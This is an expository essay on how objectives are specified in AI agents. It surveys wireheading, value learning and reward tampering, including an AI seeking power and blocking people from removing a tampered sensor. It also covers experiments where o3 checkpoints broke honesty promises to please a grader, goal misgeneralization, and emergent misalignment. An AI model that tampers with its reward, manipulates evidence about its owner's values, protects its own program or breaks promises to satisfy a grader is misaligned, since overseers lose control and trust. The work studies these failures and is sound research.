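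The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to generalize and acquire new skills. If one program reaches a given strength at chess after a thousand games and another needs ten million, the first is better at acquiring the skill. Fast learners also get higher Legg–Hutter scores, but only because slow ones miss rewards while they learn. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, regards Chollet's definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's, since both use Kolmogorov complexity and equate simplicity with generality. Chollet's definition also leaves the objective open, because someone has to decide which skills to test and what counts as success.

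Even a definition of intelligence based on prediction can depend on a goal. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six kinds of definition and prefers the one based on prediction, but finds that predictive ability alone doesn't explain how predictions lead to benefits. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions, and a benefit has to be measured by some goal.

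Bennett makes the more basic objection that Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as separable from goals and so endorse the orthogonality thesis. In Bennett's view, whether software succeeds depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment, which includes the person who judges the result. Changing the hardware or the judge can turn success into failure, so a score for the software alone means little. Bennett instead treats a system's purpose as what it does. A task consists of a body, an environment and a set of goals, and one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some others. This avoids weights but leaves many systems unranked. If one robot can cook and drive and another can cook and sing, neither is more adaptable.

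Bennett is right that the formula assumes the separation between intelligence and goals, because it represents the agent as π and makes the goal part of the environment, μ. The formula therefore isn't evidence that the two are separable in real machines. It is also weaker than the orthogonality thesis, which concerns an agent's own final goals. AIXI pursues reward in every environment, and only the way to earn it varies.

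Legg and Hutter had doubts about placing the goal in the environment. They observed that the universe doesn't issue rewards to particular agents, and that the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person who touches it. But if the agent had complete control over its reward, it could give itself the maximum. They thought a more accurate model would have a third part, a goal system separate from both the agent and the environment, which would interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly.

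## Where the objective sits: reward signals, utility functions and value learning

Designers can put the objective somewhere other than in the environment to try to stop an agent from rewarding itself. In three well-known designs, the agent predicts what each action would lead to, scores the predictions, and takes the action with the highest expected score. The designs differ in how they calculate the score.

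### One decision rule, three objectives

Write f for a complete possible history, including everything the agent may do and observe in the future. Write P(f | a) for the probability of that history if the agent takes action a now and chooses well afterwards. The three designs value the action as follows:

- Reward agent: V(a) = Σ P(f | a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)
- Observation-utility agent: V(a) = Σ P(f | a) × U(f)
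- Value learner: V(a) = Σ P(f | a) × [Σ P(U | f) × U(f)]

A reward agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive. An observation-utility agent applies its own utility function U to the history. A value learner is uncertain which utility function is right, so it scores the history with every candidate and averages the scores, weighting each candidate U by P(U | f), which depends on how strongly the evidence in that history supports it.

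In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed value learners because reward agents "will often work at cross-purposes to us". A value learner can pursue any utility function, as long as its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function.

Suppose a robot looks after a greenhouse. If it is a reward agent, it tries to get the owner to press a button that sends it a point. If it is an observation-utility agent, it might count the days on which the soil sensor reads between 40 and 60 per cent. If it is a value learner, it might not know whether the owner cares about the tomatoes or the flowers, and would treat the owner's remarks as evidence.

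To apply the value learner's formula, suppose the robot has enough water for one bed and thinks its owner is equally likely to care about only the tomatoes or only the flowers. Saving the tomatoes is worth 10 points if the owner cares about them, saving the flowers is worth 8 if the owner cares about them, and saving the wrong bed is worth nothing. Watering immediately therefore has an expected value of 5 for the tomatoes and 4 for the flowers. If asking the owner first reduces the value by 1 point, asking has an expected value of (10 + 8)/2 − 1 = 8, so the robot asks.

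Each of the first two designs is a special case of the next. The total reward in a history is a function of that history, so a reward agent is an observation-utility agent whose utility function depends only on the reward signal. An observation-utility agent is a value learner that gives all the weight to one candidate utility function. In the first two designs, a designer can replace the objective without changing the agent's predictions. The value learner's beliefs and objective are harder to separate, because its beliefs about the owner's remarks help determine what it pursues.

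### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) imagines a device between the world and an agent's sensors. This "delusion box" runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can replace its real observations with others. The box stands for any such shortcut, including reprogramming the hardware that issues rewards. Researchers call taking these shortcuts wireheading. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) traces the name to rats that neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

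Ring and Orseau calculated when a reward agent would use the box. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. If the agent programs the box to report a reward of 1, it gets 1 whenever the box exists, so this choice is worth at least P. Not using the box is worth at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1

because even in a world without a box the reward can't exceed 1. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds Pr + 1 − P, which rearranges to

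P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists. If r is 0.9, the threshold is about 91 per cent. The threshold is below 100 per cent whenever r is less than 1, so an agent that explores until it is almost certain the box exists will use it.

The agent may also switch earlier from ordinary work to trying to use a box. The calculation assumes that if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and ordinary work earns the full reward. If ordinary work earns 0.5 whether or not there is a box, the agent switches once P exceeds one-half.

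Ring and Orseau considered four agents, all modelled on AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward maximizer:

| Agent | What it tries to do | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward agent | Receive reward | Yes, to report a constant reward of 1 |
| Goal seeker | Reach a goal, judged by its observations, as early as possible | Yes, to show itself the goal |
| Prediction seeker | Predict its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
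| Knowledge seeker | Rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible | Not consistently |

The goal seeker shows that an agent with its own utility function can still wirehead. It receives no reward, but its utility depends only on its observations, which the box controls. That utility halves with each step of delay. If the box can display the goal in two steps and reaching it without the box takes five, the goal seeker uses the box once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 2²⁻⁵, or one-eighth.

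A reward agent needs to alter only one number and can still see the world around it. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their other observations, so they can no longer see the world. The knowledge seeker avoids this because it can't use the box to learn anything about the world behind it.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and they give full proofs only where possible. Their argument about the knowledge seeker applies to a version that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

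Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the program can only be replaced by one that repeats a single useless action. They argue that the best possible reward agent then behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own program. Because the box provides full reward for as long as the agent remains intact, what the designers meant to reward no longer affects its behaviour.

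They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But a knowledge seeker has a very particular objective, as Hibbard points out, and most designers want something else. For example, a robot that floods the greenhouse to learn how the plants react avoids delusion but doesn't help the owner.

### Scoring the world instead of the sensors

Hibbard kept the utility function but applied it to the agent's model of the environment. The agent infers this model from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model's state. Hibbard compares this to a dog owner whose dogs are out of sight. The owner believes they are resting in the kitchen, and so judges that they are reasonably happy. An owner who cares about the dogs has a reason to avoid anything that would give a false picture of how they are.

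With this kind of utility function, the greenhouse robot gains nothing by holding a damp sponge against the soil sensor. The sensor would read 50 per cent, but the robot's model would still represent the soil as dry.

In Hibbard's first worked example, the world contains three switches whose settings normally follow a fixed cycle. At each step, one of the switches has a 1 per cent chance of taking the wrong setting. The agent sees two switches, and its utility function gives it a point for correctly guessing the third. The agent also has a delusion box that can overwrite what it sees.

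After learning during training how the switches work, the agent can infer the hidden switch's setting from its observations of the other two. If it turns on the box, it has to rely on old observations. After 70 steps, the chance that no switch has taken a wrong setting falls to about one-half. The agent therefore expects to guess less accurately with the box on, so it leaves it off. This doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose agents calculated utility from observations alone.

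Hibbard demonstrates the repair with examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. In the switch example, the agent leaves the box off because the switches are slightly unpredictable. If they followed the cycle perfectly, an agent that had learned the cycle could keep guessing correctly without observing them, so it would have no reason to prefer accurate observations.

The designer also has to describe the objective before the agent has a model. In the switch example, the description is "the variable that is not observed", and the agent has to find something in its model that matches. Hibbard's more realistic example assigns a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent has to identify both John Smith and his health. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that this approach won't work in every environment but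 expects it to work for agents that people design for the physical world.

### Learning a utility function from rewards

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user pleasant delusions, to compare reward agents with agents whose utility depends on the state of the world. A reward agent would enter the machine, but the other kind would not. The paper also points out that such a utility function is hard to write for a vague aim such as making people happy. Writing one is harder still if the agent's model of the world is a neural network that its designers can't interpret, while giving rewards is much easier.

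Value reinforcement learning is a proposal in which the agent receives rewards but treats them as evidence about an unknown utility function. A person observes the state of the world and issues a reward equal to that state's true utility, but the agent's sensor may distort the reward. For example, a chess agent could learn from a referee's rewards which positions are wins, or it could alter its sensor to always read 1.

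Treating reward as evidence about utility doesn't by itself remove an agent's reason to alter its sensor. Suppose the agent sees a reward of 1 in some position and takes it as the position's true utility. It then rules out every utility function that gives the position a different score. Its estimate of a position's utility therefore always equals the reward it sees. Everitt and Hutter proved that such an agent values every action exactly as a reward agent does, so it has the same reason to alter its sensor.

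They solved this by making the agent compare two probabilities for each possible reward. One is the probability that the agent will see that reward in a given state. The other is the probability that the reward is correct for that state, given what the agent believes about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two probabilities are equal for every state the action might lead to.

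Suppose rewards can be −1, 0 or 1, and the chess agent has no idea which positions are wins. If it alters its sensor, it is certain to see a reward of 1, but it thinks the position has only a one-third chance of deserving that reward. Because these probabilities differ, the agent is not allowed to alter the sensor. Ordinary moves are allowed because a working sensor reports the true utility, so the probabilities match.

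For an agent that follows this rule, the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(U) × U(s)

where the sum covers all possible states s and all candidate utility functions U. The reward has disappeared from the formula, so the agent gains nothing from a false one.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it actually sees. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Looking at a picture of milk instead would break the rule.

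Designers using the rule don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading, but they must supply initial probabilities for the candidate utility functions that match the rewards the agent expects from a working sensor. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably, and they mainly analyse the case of one action and one reward. The rule can also fail if the initial probabilities are badly wrong. If every candidate utility function gave the highest possible value to a state with an altered sensor, the two probabilities would agree and the agent would be free to alter the sensor.

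### Influencing the evidence

Other value learners have a similar problem, including those that infer what people want by watching what they do. Everitt and Hutter warn that the simplest agents of this kind may alter their observations so that the evidence favours a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

For the greenhouse robot, asking the owner had an expected value of 8. Suppose the robot can instead play itself a recording of the owner saying "tomatoes", at a loss of 1 point. If its rule for evidence treats the recording as a real remark, it assigns all the probability to tomatoes. The plan's expected value is then 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot plays the recording. If the rule takes into account that the robot chose the recording, the probabilities stay at one-half and the plan's expected value is 5 − 1 = 4. The value learner's formula is the same in both cases, and only P(U | f) differs.

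*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents that manipulate how they acquire their values. It gives conditions under which this is a problem for some types of agents, and an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely.

Manipulation is harder to define when the agent influences the person instead of the sensor. Suppose the robot neglects the flowers until the owner loses interest in them and says so. The remark is sincere and the robot heard it correctly. The formula can't determine whether a preference counts if the agent helped to cause it, so the designers have to decide. Assistance games, in which a machine and a person act together to serve the person's preferences, are another approach to learning what people want.

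### AIXI with other objectives

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to maximize any continuous utility function over histories and proved that a best policy exists for each such function. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's utility to any desired precision. Discounted reward meets this condition, but the goal of pressing a button infinitely often does not, because no finite record shows whether the agent will achieve it. In this idealized setting, designers can therefore change the objective without changing how the agent forms its beliefs.

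They also had to decide how to treat hypotheses that stop making predictions after some number of steps. One interpretation is that the agent dies then. A reward agent automatically counts everything after its death as zero, but an agent with a general utility function needs a score for a history that ends early.

One of their examples is an environment with two acts. Act 1 gives a reward of 1. Act 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the history has a one-half probability of ending before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing act 1 is worth 1, and always choosing act 2 is worth 2/3, so the safe policy is better.

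Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. If histories never ended, this would not change the agent's choice. Here, however, the safe policy is now worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent chooses the dangerous act. Counting death as zero is therefore part of the objective, and it can determine whether an agent tries to survive.

A hypothesis that makes no predictions can be interpreted as representing either the agent's death or ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for the death interpretation. They show how to calculate expected utility when the agent's beliefs allow a range of probabilities, and they recover AIXI's usual reward formula as a special case.

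### The dispute over trained agents

Wyeth and Hutter wanted alternatives to reward partly for safety reasons. They cite a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne to support the view that AIXI would seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne imagined a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from past experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. An agent that plans to maximize reward has a reason to find out, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Once it learns the paper works, it also has a reason to stop people from taking the paper away.

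In an essay from the same year, "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner argued that training by reward does not automatically produce an agent that aims at reward. In Turner's account, reward acts on the agent from outside, by strengthening whatever computations led to a rewarded action. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes Turner's example of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view. Reward can strengthen this pattern even if the robot has no concept of reward. Training also won't strengthen tampering with the reward sensor if the robot never does it during training.

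These arguments start from different kinds of agent. AIXI's decision rule contains its reward, so it pursues reward by definition. A trained network needn't contain such a rule, but a capable one might learn to work out what earns reward and then do it, since this would also score well in training. Whether real models do this is an empirical question.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

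Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A grader in their study is an automated process that scores a model's outputs. If the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the models believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers intended.

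The researchers wrote descriptions of fictional worlds and used a language model to turn each into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They trained one copy of the model under test on documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and another authority (the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law) preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. After training, they gave both copies coding tasks and measured how far each copy's style followed the grader's supposed preference.

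The styles were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents described what the authorities preferred but not how AI models behaved, because the models might have imitated that behaviour.

An earlier version of the test, which described only one authority at a time, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain style and inferred that the leadership must favor it too. The new test removed this ambiguity by describing two authorities with opposing preferences. To check it, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three.

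The main experiments used checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of this trend varied from one to another. Preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

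Another test forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
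| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The belief that the grader rewarded task completion about doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. When the late checkpoint had read that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred task completion.

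Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that had learned to exploit flaws in its tests.

A model that had learned only fixed habits, like the trash-grabbing robot, would have no reason to change its behaviour after reading about its grader. The results therefore show that training can produce models that respond to what they believe earns reward, but not that these models want reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if its reason for pleasing the grader is to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Following a grader's preferences is also different from taking control of the reward, which is what happens in the camera example. The tests covered only certain coding tasks, and the o3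 checkpoints had none of the safety training that developers normally add before release.

### Why training might favour reward seeking

A trait can become more common in training without causing reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and those answers earn 0.8 on average while the rest earn 0.6. If a training step multiplies each answer's probability by its reward and divides by the average reward of 0.7, the share that mentions the grader rises from 50 to about 57 per cent. The step has the same effect whether mentioning the grader raised the reward or the better answers happened to mention it. In the paper's simplest experiment, reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and traits correlated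 with reward became more common.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. They tested it in experiments with different reinforcement learning pipelines. They argue that developers need to know which pressures favour misaligned traits before they can address the root cause.

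Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to reach the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward seeking more likely to emerge. To see why this could happen, suppose a model has 1,000 training episodes split evenly among environments, each with its own useful trick. With 10 environments, the model can practise each trick 100 times. With 500, it can practise each trick only twice, but it can still practise working out what the grader rewards in all 1,000 episodes. In the toy model, reward seeking that starts out rarer can still come to dominate if training is sufficiently more diverse.

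Trying to do what the developers intend also works across environments, so training on varied environments doesn't by itself favour reward seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. The accuracy of the grader may matter more. If the grader rewards the wrong answer on 2 tasks in 100, a reward seeker can get full marks on those tasks, while a model that follows the developers' intentions loses them. With a perfect grader, both models could earn the same reward, and training would then favour neither.

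## Swapping objectives: goal-conditioned and instruction-following systems

Turning a dial changes a thermostat's target temperature, but a reinforcement learning agent normally has to be retrained when its reward changes. Over the past decade, engineers have built systems that take the objective as an input, so one trained network can pursue many goals.

### One network for many goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the function Q(s, a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues added the goal as a third input, making it Q(s, a, g). An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q for its current g has a goal-conditioned policy. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the usual network for computing this function, in which one part encodes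 the state and action, another encodes the goal, and a third combines the two into a value. What the network learns about one goal therefore carries over to similar ones.

Goal-conditioned agents are hard to train if they earn reward only on reaching the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that has to set a row of switches to a target pattern by flipping one at a time. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an untrained agent will almost never get a reward to learn from.

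Their solution, hindsight relabelling, reuses a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. A hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right has learned how to score in a net that stands further to the right. Suppose a robot arm has to push a box along a track from square 0 to square 7. Each push earns 0 if it leaves the box on the goal square and −1 otherwise. The arm makes three pushes and the box ends up on square 5:

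| Push | Reward if the goal is 7 | Reward if the goal is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 2 | −1 | −1 |
| From 2 to 3 | −1 | −1 |
| From 3 to 5 | −1 | 0 |

Only the right-hand column contains information about which pushes were good. If the box stays where it is after the last push and the discount factor is 0.98, the values for goal 5 are −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98 for the first push, −1 for the second and 0 for the last. The agent stores both versions and trains on them, which it can do because the goal affects which pushes the arm makes but not how each push moves the box.

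With relabelling, the same learning method could solve rows of 50 switches instead of 13. Andrychowicz and colleagues also gave a simulated robot arm three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it. The arm learned all three almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. It also learned faster when the goal varied between attempts than when it stayed the same, so the researchers recommend training on many goals even if only one matters.

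### A policy for any reward

A goal-conditioned agent accepts only the kind of goal it trained on. If it learned to reach positions, it cannot then be told to reach the nearer of two, or to reach one while avoiding another. Touati and Ollivier (2021) proposed a way to lift this restriction in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*. Their agent explores without any reward, then computes a policy once someone supplies a reward. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent does not train further for the new reward.

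The method relies on predictions that don't involve reward. Suppose a robot in a hall can go left or right, and then follows some fixed routine. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted time in each place might be:

| First move | Hall | Kitchen | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Right | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A move's value is the sum of its table entries, each multiplied by the reward for being in that place. The same table can be used with different rewards. If the kitchen earns 1 and everywhere else earns 0, left is worth 6 and right is worth 1. If the garden earns 1 and the kitchen earns −1, left is worth −5 and right is worth 4.

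But this table holds for only one routine, and the best routine depends on the reward. Touati and Ollivier therefore train a whole family of policies, each labelled by a list of d numbers, z. They also train two networks, a forward one, F, and a backward one, B, to satisfy

time in s′ after taking a in s ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

policy z in state s: take the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z

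The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding them up, and ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. When a reward r arrives, the system computes

z(r) = average of r(s) × B(s) over the training data

and follows the policy with that label. To see why this works, put z(r) into the first formula. F(s, a, z(r)) · z(r) is then the value of action a under reward r for an agent that goes on to follow this policy. The policy already picks the action with the highest such value in every state, and a policy with that property is optimal.

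Because z(r) is an average of rewards multiplied by fixed numbers, users can combine objectives by arithmetic. Adding the B of two targets sends the agent to the nearer one, and subtracting the B of a forbidden place makes the agent avoid it. Flipping the sign of every reward turns z(r) into −z(r). In tests on mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman, the best versions reached positions about as well as agents built only to do that.

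Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, used the method to control a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The user can prompt a single policy with a reward, a pose to reach or a motion to copy. A pose becomes z = B(pose), and a motion becomes a series of such sums over the next few poses. Part of the robot's objective stays fixed, however. In training, the policy maximized

F · z + λ₁ × (human-like movement) + λ₂ × (physical safety)

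where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms. A prompt supplies z, but it can't remove the other terms, which Li and colleagues included partly to keep the robot from damaging itself.

The word "all" in Touati and Ollivier's title also needs qualifying, because their guarantee assumes perfect training and a large enough d. With a smaller d, the system treats any reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero and blurs fine detail. In one maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state–action pairs, which is infinite in a continuous world. For any smaller d, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values.

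Zheng and colleagues also found that the original method failed to settle on a correct answer in a world with only three states, apparently because F and the policies depend on each other. Their simpler version learns predictions for one fixed policy and then improves on it once. Its average score was higher than the original's in eight of ten benchmark domains, though several gaps were small. The score rose from 246 to 645 for a simulated four-legged robot and fell from 400 to 379 for a two-legged walker.

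Some objectives, such as the drone owner's wish for a fair coin toss between two villages, are not rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method can miss an optimal policy that chooses at random, and proposes a variant that covers a wider class of objectives. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out another assumption, that the reward is fully known when the agent starts to act. Unlike the value learner in the greenhouse, such an agent has no reason to ask which flower bed its owner cares about.

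### Goals given in words

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers train it to predict ordinary text and then train it further to carry out instructions. A user's instruction is part of the text the model is given, so it has the same role as g in a goal-conditioned policy. A new instruction changes what the model does without changing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

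The robot arm's goal comes with an exact test of whether the box is on the right square, but an instruction like "Make this report friendlier" does not. How a model carries out that instruction depends on what it has learned about reports and friendliness, and other associations from training can interfere. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language model agent in simple grid worlds with a goal stated in the prompt. The agent succeeded every time it needed a key to unlock a door on the way, but such objects also influenced its behaviour when they had no use. The paper conjectures that the agent had absorbed the link between keys and progress in games, and that the prompt didn't fully suppress it.

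An instruction affects a model's behaviour in the conversation it appears in, and deleting it restores the earlier behaviour. Training changes the weights, which the model uses for every input, so it can change how the model tends to behave in general, including how readily it follows instructions.

### Learning from human feedback

The standard way to train a language model towards what people like is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They showed people four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best. They then fitted a reward model r, which scores continuations so that the probability of a person picking continuation i is

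exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

A model that only maximized r would soon produce gibberish that happened to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write ρ(y | x) for the probability that the starting model continues text x with y, and π(y | x) for the same probability in the model under training. The objective is to maximize

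E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, ρ)

where KL(π, ρ) is the average of log[π(y | x)/ρ(y | x)] over the trained model's own outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

π\*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the objective, for each x, as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π\*). Training can affect only the second term, which is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise.

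So the ideal result is the starting model with each output reweighted by exp(r/β). Suppose a story has three possible continuations:

| Continuation | r | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1, r reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% | 83% |
| Neutral | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% | 15% |
| Cheerful | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% | 2% |

A weaker penalty gives the reward more influence, but a continuation that the starting model would never produce keeps a probability of zero. A paper included in Korbak's *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) argues that such training is "better viewed as Bayesian inference". On this view, the starting model is a prior belief about what to write, and exp(r/β) is the evidence that updates it. The objective then changes the model's behaviour without replacing everything the model had before.

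Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to train GPT-2 to write happier continuations, which people preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time. Summarization went less well, because even after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. People still preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The reward model had learned the raters' standard, which differed slightly from the one the researchers intended.

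### The sign error

While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still kept the model close to natural language. In effect, the model's ideal became ρ × exp(−r/β), as in the last column of the table.

Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even from innocent openings. The researchers called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

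This is about as close as engineering practice has come to multiplying a utility function by minus one. The training method, the data and the starting model's command of English worked for both the intended objective and the reversed one. A rule that the researchers had added for another reason determined what counted as worst, so the model did not learn to produce gloomy text, the natural opposite of cheerful text.

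### Capable agents with the wrong goal

The sign error gave the model a bad objective, and the model learned it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes such misspecified goals from misgeneralized ones, where a model generalizes wrongly from its training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

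Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training the agent could earn just as much by heading right as by seeking the coin.

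Other agents made similar mistakes. One learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. Another earned reward for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, even those it didn't need.

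The CoinRun agent's actor, which chose the moves, and its critic, which estimated future reward during training, had different wrong goals. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. An actor with the same goal would have stopped at the wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

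*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem to how rarely training levels distinguish the two goals. If the coin is out of the way in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always goes right averages 9.99 points instead of 10, so training does little to correct it. The paper proposes minimizing the agent's largest expected shortfall instead of maximizing its average score. The shortfall in the rare level is the full 10 points, but the method helps only if training includes such a level.

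More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

The agent arguably made no mistake, because nothing in its training favoured the coin over the right-hand end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training which is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one. The agent could still dodge obstacles when the levels changed, so its skill was separable from its goal to that extent. But even if the data is to blame rather than the agent, the designers could not choose the goal just by writing down the right reward.

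### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a language model on one narrow behaviour can change many others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

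*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code, or in those trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Damage from retraining therefore does not fully explain the effect.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with different data. Turner and colleagues, whose work is described in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), trained three families of open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In one case, a very small addition to the network's weights was enough. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41 per cent. *Not All Misalignment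 Is Alike* (2026) notes that insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, whereas incorrect advice produces models that make directly harmful recommendations.

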